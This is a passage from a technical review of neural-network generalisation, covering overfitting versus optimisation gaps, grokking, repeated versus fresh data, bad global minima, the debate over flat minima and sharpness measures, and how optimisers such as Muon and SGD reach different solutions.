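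Training longer does not reliably cure overfitting. Tian and colleagues also found a case in which the network did not learn to solve the unseen equations. Addition modulo 97 gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. An ordinary random split separates about half of these pairs, so many of the unseen equations also appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped. When Tian and colleagues kept both members of every pair on the same side of the split, accuracy on the unseen equations stayed low in runs with ten random seeds. They did not change the network, the training settings or the proportion of equations used for training.

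*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking in terms of the overall size of the weights. The training loss is typically low for all weights above a certain size, but the test loss is low only within a limited range of sizes. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into the range that works for new data. This fits Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced grokking on images and text, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

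Training longer can also make a good network worse. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* describes the run mentioned earlier, which stalled on a plateau, where the problem was an optimisation gap, then passed close to the best solution and finally overfitted. The network had two tanh units without biases, and the target was 2 tanh(x), which a single unit can represent.

The noise in the desired outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2, so even the true function has a training loss of about 0.02, half the noise variance. Any further reduction comes from fitting the noise. The paper proves that, with noisy data, the true function is almost never a critical point of the training loss, so gradient descent does not stop there. A run without noise had almost the same early stages, but its training loss kept falling near the true function instead of staying flat.

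### A high loss after one pass through the data

Developers train many language models on each text only once or a few times. In a single pass, every mini-batch is new to the network, so the training loss on a batch, measured before the network updates its weights on it, is also an estimate of the test loss. If the loss in such a run is high, the network may be too small or poorly optimised, or the text may be impossible to predict with certainty, but the cause is not overfitting.

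Xiao compared the training and held-out losses of transformers trained on web text. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, even when the models were 500 times as large and used 250,000 times as much computation. For an image network trained for many passes over CIFAR-10, the training and test errors were close at first and then separated.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, is a remedy for overfitting, but it can also help when there is none, so an improvement from it does not prove that a network was overfitting. In Xiao's experiments, it raised the test accuracy of an ImageNet network from 70.3% to 76.4% and lowered its training accuracy from about 86% to 81%, as one would expect from less overfitting. But weight decay also lowered the test loss of a language model with 151 million parameters from 2.980 to 2.952, although that model had no visible generalisation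 gap.

Repeating the data can bring overfitting back, but how soon depends on how much data there is. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) reports that GPT-2's test loss was still close to its training loss after about 30 passes over a large text collection, while an image network overfitted CIFAR-10 after about 50. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) restricted language models to 200 million tokens and found that too many passes or too many parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. Even when the generalisation gap is small, repeated text can be less useful than new text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes shrinks quickly.

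### Reused data compared with fresh data

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, its generalisation gap equals its test error, so splitting test error into training error and generalisation gap explains little. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, therefore compared training on reused data with training on fresh data. They trained two copies of each network with the same settings and number of steps. One copy made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the other made a single pass over 5 million. CIFAR-10 is too small to supply 5 million images, so they used a generative model to produce similar ones.

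They measured each network's "soft error", one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. On new images, the two copies had similar soft errors, even though one had trained on 100 times as many different images. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the difference was often within 3%.

Some differences in generalisation may also be differences in optimisation speed. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional network can. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster when no training image was repeated.

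The two copies stay similar only until the one trained on reused data has nearly fitted its training set. The difference was larger with few examples or without data augmentation (training on randomly altered versions of the images). The similarity does not extend to the test loss, which diverged drastically in the networks examined because the copy trained on reused data became overconfident.

Fresh data can even lead to worse results than repeated data. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million modulo 67. Every run used 600 million training examples in total, but the number of different examples varied:

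| Different examples | Average uses of each | Runs with at least 50% accuracy | Runs with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The networks overfitted when trained on 10 million examples. Unlimited examples made overfitting practically impossible, but the networks still failed, always giving the same answer. The same network sometimes learned the task from repeated examples, so it had enough capacity and the failure was in optimisation. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of the 19 networks trained on 100 million different examples learned the task, but no network trained on unlimited examples did.

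### What the practical tests can establish

Several common tests help to distinguish the causes of a high test loss:

| Test | Informative result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a few dozen examples | Failure suggests a programming error, bad settings or far too little capacity | Success does not show that the network can fit the full dataset |
| Train longer | A falling training loss means that the run had not finished | A flat loss may mean a minimum, a saddle or hidden progress |
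| Change the optimiser or starting weights | A lower training loss proves an optimisation gap | Finding no improvement does not prove that the gap is small |
| Widen the network | A lower training loss shows that the smaller network or its training was a limit | Extra width adds capacity but can also make optimisation easier |
| Add data | A smaller generalisation gap and a lower test loss suggest overfitting | New data can also change how well optimisation works |

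Fitting a few examples is a weak test of optimisation. The network is heavily over-parameterised for such a small task, which tends to make optimisation easiest, so failing to fit the examples is more informative than succeeding.

The most direct test for an optimisation gap is to change the optimiser. After SGD had stalled on Dauphin and colleagues' recurrent network, saddle-free Newton lowered the training error. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports a similar effect from a smaller change, in a task where the network had to reproduce an image. The optimiser, Muon, processes each update with a short inner calculation, and using 20 steps of this calculation instead of 5 lowered the training loss. The network was identical, so the runs with 5 steps had an optimisation gap.

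*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) describes a case where widening and deepening the network would have been misleading. A two-layer transformer trained to multiply two four-digit numbers got less than 1% right when its training data contained only questions and answers. The same architecture reached 100% when the data at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. The two-layer network therefore had enough capacity, but even a 12-layer network with twice as many attention heads stayed below 1% when trained on only questions and answers. Someone who had tried only the larger network might have concluded that transformers cannot represent this task.

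With standard training, the model soon learned the first two digits and the last one, but its loss on the four middle digits never fell far. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, although the plateau alone does not prove that training had reached a minimum.

Removing an optimisation gap may not improve the test loss. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a version of L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. Their test losses were comparable on average, and the paper concludes that the weights found by L-BFGS were probably overfitted. How much a lower training loss helps on new data may therefore depend on the minimum the optimiser finds, including how sharp it is.

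## Does the minimum that training reaches decide how well a network generalises?

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and these solutions can perform very differently on new data. Training can therefore reach a global minimum that generalises badly, so a high test loss does not necessarily mean that training ended in a poor local minimum. Experiments leave little doubt that the choice of solution affects generalisation, but researchers still dispute whether the shape of the loss surface around a solution indicates how well it will generalise.

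A network with two ReLU units and biases can show the difference. The training inputs are −1 and 1, and the desired output is 1 for both. The units can compute the absolute value of x, which fits both points. With incoming weights of 0, biases of 1 and outgoing weights of 1/2, they output 1 for every input, which also fits both points. At x = 3, the first solution gives 3 and the second gives 1. If the true function is the absolute value, the second solution is wrong there by 2, although its training loss and optimisation gap are both zero.

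### Steering SGD to a poor global minimum

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced such solutions in standard image networks. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in every copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these copies, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their correct labels.

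The table compares the test accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 after the second stage with its accuracy in ordinary runs that started from random weights. Every run classified at least 99.99% of the training images correctly.

| Added to plain SGD | Random starting weights | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
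| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the bad start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points but did not lower training accuracy. On other datasets and networks, the loss of accuracy reached 40%. With all three additions, the bad start did no harm.

Weight decay and augmentation change the function that training minimises, so a poor global minimum of the original function may no longer be a minimum. Momentum doesn't change the function, yet it removed nearly all of the damage, possibly because it lengthens the steps. Liu and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9, which makes steps up to ten times as long where successive gradients agree. They note that very large learning rates might also move SGD away from a bad start.

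Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start, moving the weights by about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 when it started from random weights. With all three additions, the ratio was 12.4. Much of that movement must have been shrinkage, since a ratio this large is possible only if the starting vector was more than 11 times as long as the final one.

Nobody would choose the random-label start in practice, but the experiment shows that solutions with perfect training accuracy do not all generalise about equally well, and that SGD does not find the good ones from every starting point.

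### The case for flat minima

It would help to be able to recognise a good solution from the training loss alone. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Suppose that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted sideways by a distance δ. Along a direction with curvature λ, a minimum of the training loss then has an extra test loss of

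λδ²/2

For a shift of 0.05, this is 0.0025 if the curvature is 2 and 0.125 if it is 100.

Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues made the idea prominent in a 2017 paper on batch size. The networks they trained with large batches fitted the training data, but ended at sharper minima and did worse on new data than networks trained with small batches. The usual explanation is that the noise from small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a large 2020 comparison by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, in which measures of sharpness correlated with generalisation more strongly than any other kind of measure they tried. That comparison used small image datasets, and critics argued that its averaging over many settings could hide cases where a measure fails.

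Correlations of this kind leave open whether flatness is the cause. Pierre Foret and colleagues took a more direct approach with sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which they published in 2021. SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step first moves a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

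ε = ρ∇L(wₖ)/‖∇L(wₖ)‖

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ + ε)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. In the original experiments, it lowered the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. Later work found it especially useful for vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. But SAM changes the whole course of training, so these results don't establish that flatness at the end point produced the gains.

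### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that any ReLU network that generalises well has arbitrarily sharp versions that make identical predictions, because its units can be rescaled. The same rescaling connects the minima (a, 1/a) on the two-weight surface. They all have the same test loss, but their sharpness is 2 at a = 1, about 100 at a = 10 and about 10,000 at a = 100.

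The argument from shifted surfaces fails here because rescaling the weights also changes the size of the shift. Suppose again that the desired output in new data is 1.2 times the input. The minima of the test loss lie on the curve ab = 1.2, which is about 0.13 away from (1, 1) but only 0.02 from (10, 0.1). The curvature is fifty times as high at the second point, but the squared shift is about a fiftieth as large, so the extra test loss is 0.02 at both points.

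SAM does reach flatter minima on this surface, but this brings no benefit because the network's predictions stay essentially the same throughout. Close to the curve ab = 1, each SAM step reduces the difference a² − b² by a fraction of at least about 2ηρ². With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, a run that starts near (10, 0.1) halves the difference within about 14,000 steps and keeps drifting towards (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve.

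Dinh and colleagues showed that raw sharpness cannot determine generalisation by itself. Sharpness could still correlate usefully with generalisation among the networks that training produces, because ordinary training rarely ends at the lopsided settings their argument relies on. A better measure than raw sharpness may also be possible.

### Testing measures that rescaling cannot change

One such measure, adaptive sharpness, is the largest rise in the loss when every weight changes by at most a fixed fraction of its own size. On the two-weight surface, raising both weights by 1% changes their product from 1 to 1.0201, whether they start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness is therefore the same at every point on the curve of minima.

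Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on large collections of trained networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). With cross-entropy loss, a network that already classifies its training data correctly can appear flatter just because its logits are larger, so they also computed sharpness with the logits scaled to a standard size. They used rank correlation to measure how closely sharpness tracked test error. A value of 1 means that the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error, and 0 means that it does so in half of all pairs.

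| Networks | What varied between them | Link between adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rate | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet, and negative on several sets of unusual images |
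| 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 to at most 1% training error | Learning rate, augmentation and use of SAM | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the treatment of logits |

The test errors of the first group ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to predict. For BERT, a correlation of 0.04 means that the sharper network did worse in about 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Flatter networks did tend to perform better among CIFAR-10 residual networks that shared the same augmentation, which may explain why earlier studies of similar networks were more favourable. The relationship did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks with different augmentation. For vision transformers, it was inconsistent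 even among networks with the same augmentation.

Sharpness may largely reflect the learning rate. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained at higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, and high rates often help when training starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, a high rate can damage useful features the network already has, and flatness is then associated with worse results on unfamiliar data.

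The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. In a "diagonal" linear network, each input has its own pair of weights u and v, and the prediction depends only on the products β = uv. For suitably prepared data, one measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling the weights equals the sum of the absolute values of the β's, and another equals the largest absolute value. The solution β = (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the first measure but sharper by the second. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is a better one when all matter about equally.

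Defenders of sharpness have looked for a measure that avoids these failures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one based on how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed, and reports a strong correlation on the same collections of vision transformers and CLIP models. But it compares sharpness with the generalisation gap, whereas the main results of Andriushchenko and colleagues concern test error. The two can rank networks differently when the networks do not fit their training data fully. A network with 20% training error and 25% test error has a smaller gap than one with 2% and 22%, but a higher test error.

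Other results suggest that good generalisation does not depend on flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) compared networks trained with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM, all of which are meant to improve generalisation. Networks trained with these methods tended to reach sharper minima. The same pattern appeared in a small language task that used names from 15 country categories. A more complicated function may need a sharper minimum, in which case a sharp minimum could be a sign that the network has learned more.

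### Finding good networks by guessing

If flatness does not explain why training tends to find solutions that generalise well, such solutions may be more common than those that generalise poorly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this without gradient descent. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a network classified all its training images correctly. They counted that network as trained.

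The method is practical only for tiny datasets. Coin tosses would correctly label all 16 images in a two-class dataset once in 65,536 attempts on average, and all 32 images in a larger one once in about 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The network was large enough that it could have fit the training images and still misclassified all 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks did well on new images, far better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD.

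They explain this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. A method that does not favour any of these settings will therefore usually find one that generalises well. If so, generalisation would come mostly from the network's architecture, and gradient descent would matter mainly because it finds a fit in a reasonable time. They also tested gradient-free searches on somewhat larger datasets and got similar results, though they acknowledge that these searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

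Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size, then matched guessed networks with SGD-trained ones by training loss. Without this matching, SGD did much better, because most guessed networks fit the data with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for this network and produce very large logits. With logits this large, the loss and its gradient are almost zero once the network classifies every image correctly, so training practically stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number leaves its classifications unchanged.

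Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Guessed networks do much better than chance (about 50%), so the architecture does make good solutions more likely. But SGD with a proper initialisation made nearly four-fifths fewer errors than guessing. When Peleg and Hein trained guessed networks further with SGD, almost all of them improved, even though they already fitted every training image. The best solutions must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that do so.

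Wider networks did better with SGD but about the same with guessing. With so few training images, deeper networks did worse with guessing and either worse or no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not expect depth to hurt when data are plentiful.

Theory now supports parts of both positions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, using a product of weight matrices. As the width grows, guessed solutions become no better on the unmeasured part than weights drawn without looking at the data. Each entry of a wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries become nearly independent and the measured part is little help in predicting the rest. Gradient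 descent from small weights still recovers the matrix, so it is provably needed in such cases. With greater depth, guessing improves until it is perfect, because products of many random matrices tend towards low rank. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth in image networks.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks of width W and depth D. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data. If one draws weights uniformly from all those that fit n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

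wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithms. The reason is that a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, so solutions equivalent to it fill a large volume. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Madhow and Wang's bound grows with width, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing fails in that same setting. The 16-image experiments are also far outside the range where the bound is useful. Nobody can guess weights that fit 50,000 images, so the relative importance of architecture and gradient descent in ordinary training is still unmeasured.

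### Two optimisers, two solutions

Changing the optimiser can also change which solution training reaches. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the side effects of Muon, an optimiser that the developers of some recent language models have adopted for its speed. For each weight matrix, Muon takes the running average of the gradients, with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, and steps along an approximation of −UVᵀ. This gives every direction in the update the same strength, however weak it was in the averaged gradient.

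In a linear network with two weight matrices, gradient descent learns the modes of the data one at a time, but a simplified Muon, with no momentum and an exact decomposition, learns them all at once. Under simplified Muon, each layer grows at a constant rate in every mode, so a mode of strength s is complete when both layers have reached √s. If two modes have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one about four times as fast as the weaker one, while simplified Muon completes the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger one. Simplified Muon avoids the saddles between modes but loses gradient descent's simplicity bias.

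In a small routing task, how well the network generalised depended on the optimiser. Seven input sources and seven output channels are all connected through one shared hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the correct output depends only on the number. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. SGD and simplified Muon both brought the training loss to essentially zero. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35 combinations, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised the training combinations and did poorly on the rest. The shared layer had a rank of about four with SGD and a much higher effective rank with simplified Muon.

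The researchers found a similar difference with the full version of Muon in a two-layer transformer. After the transformer had learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, they tested it on steps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on steps of −2 as on steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly.

Neither optimiser is better in general. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit itself and did better once the pixel was removed. When it was bright, Muon did better, because SGD tends to learn the dominant feature, which was now the pixel. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks may rely on the simplest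 feature even when more complex ones predict the answer better.

A method that passes saddles quickly can save a lot of time, but these results show that in some tasks the slow route leads to a solution that works more widely. Dragutinović and colleagues used small, artificial tasks designed to have a shared structure, and they leave open whether the same happens in large language models.

### Language models with the same loss but different abilities

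If two language models have equal training losses after a single pass over a large text collection, their test losses are also about equal, whichever regions of the loss surface they are in. The models can still perform differently on other kinds of text or after further training.

The BERT models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network with the same data and settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences was very similar, but on one type of sentence from a different test set it ranged from 5% to 55%. The solution that fine-tuning reached therefore affected how well a model generalised to those sentences, and adaptive sharpness did not identify the solutions that generalised better.

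*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studied pre-trained models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Models with a lower pre-training loss usually performed better after fine-tuning, but some performed worse, and models with similar losses sometimes reached different accuracies. The weight decay that gave the lowest pre-training loss did not always give the best fine-tuned model.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds evidence that flatness helps. Its experiments reduced sharpness by using SAM, higher peak learning rates or a shorter final decay. The resulting models forgot less of their earlier training for a given amount of new learning, and compression harmed them less, even though their pre-training loss was not always lower. Flatness plausibly helps here because fine-tuning and compression move the weights, and the loss rises less if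 the surface nearby is flat. This connection is more direct than the one between flatness and performance on new data. But in models with about a billion parameters, SAM did not reduce forgetting after further training on a collection of music, although it did after training on mathematics and on general instructions.

Batch size may be another way to steer pre-training, since Zhou and colleagues found that small batches lead to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. But weight decay, learning rate and batch size all affect more than where training ends, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of the minimum reached.

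### Changing only the minimum

A decisive experiment would change the minimum while holding the architecture, the data and the training loss fixed. Most existing experiments fail to meet one of these conditions. Liu and colleagues matched training accuracy, but cross-entropy can differ between networks that classify every example correctly. The dispute over guessing was largely about how to match the losses of networks with weights of different sizes. The routing task comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it is tiny.

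For image networks, researchers could start some runs from ordinary initial weights, some from weights trained on random labels and some from weights reached by another optimiser. They could then finish every run with the same optimiser and stop it at the same training loss, measured on unaltered images and without any weight penalty. If the groups still differed on new data by more than runs with different seeds normally do, the difference would have to come from the solutions the runs reached.

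Comparing solutions from different starting points does not isolate the effect of flatness, because the solutions differ in many ways at once. The low-loss paths between trained networks could help, because the architecture and data stay the same along such a path and the training loss hardly changes. One could record test loss and sharpness at many points on each path, using a measure of sharpness that rescaling the weights does not affect. If test loss rose and fell with sharpness on most paths, across several architectures and datasets, the case that flat minima generalise better would be much stronger. If test loss changed where sharpness did not, some other property of the solution would have to be responsible.

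With language models, one could stop several pre-training runs at the same loss on held-out text and then fine-tune them all in the same way. The losses would need to match separately on common and rare tokens, because models with the same average loss may differ in which tokens they predict better. Any later difference between the models would then be easier to attribute to the region of the loss surface that each run had reached.
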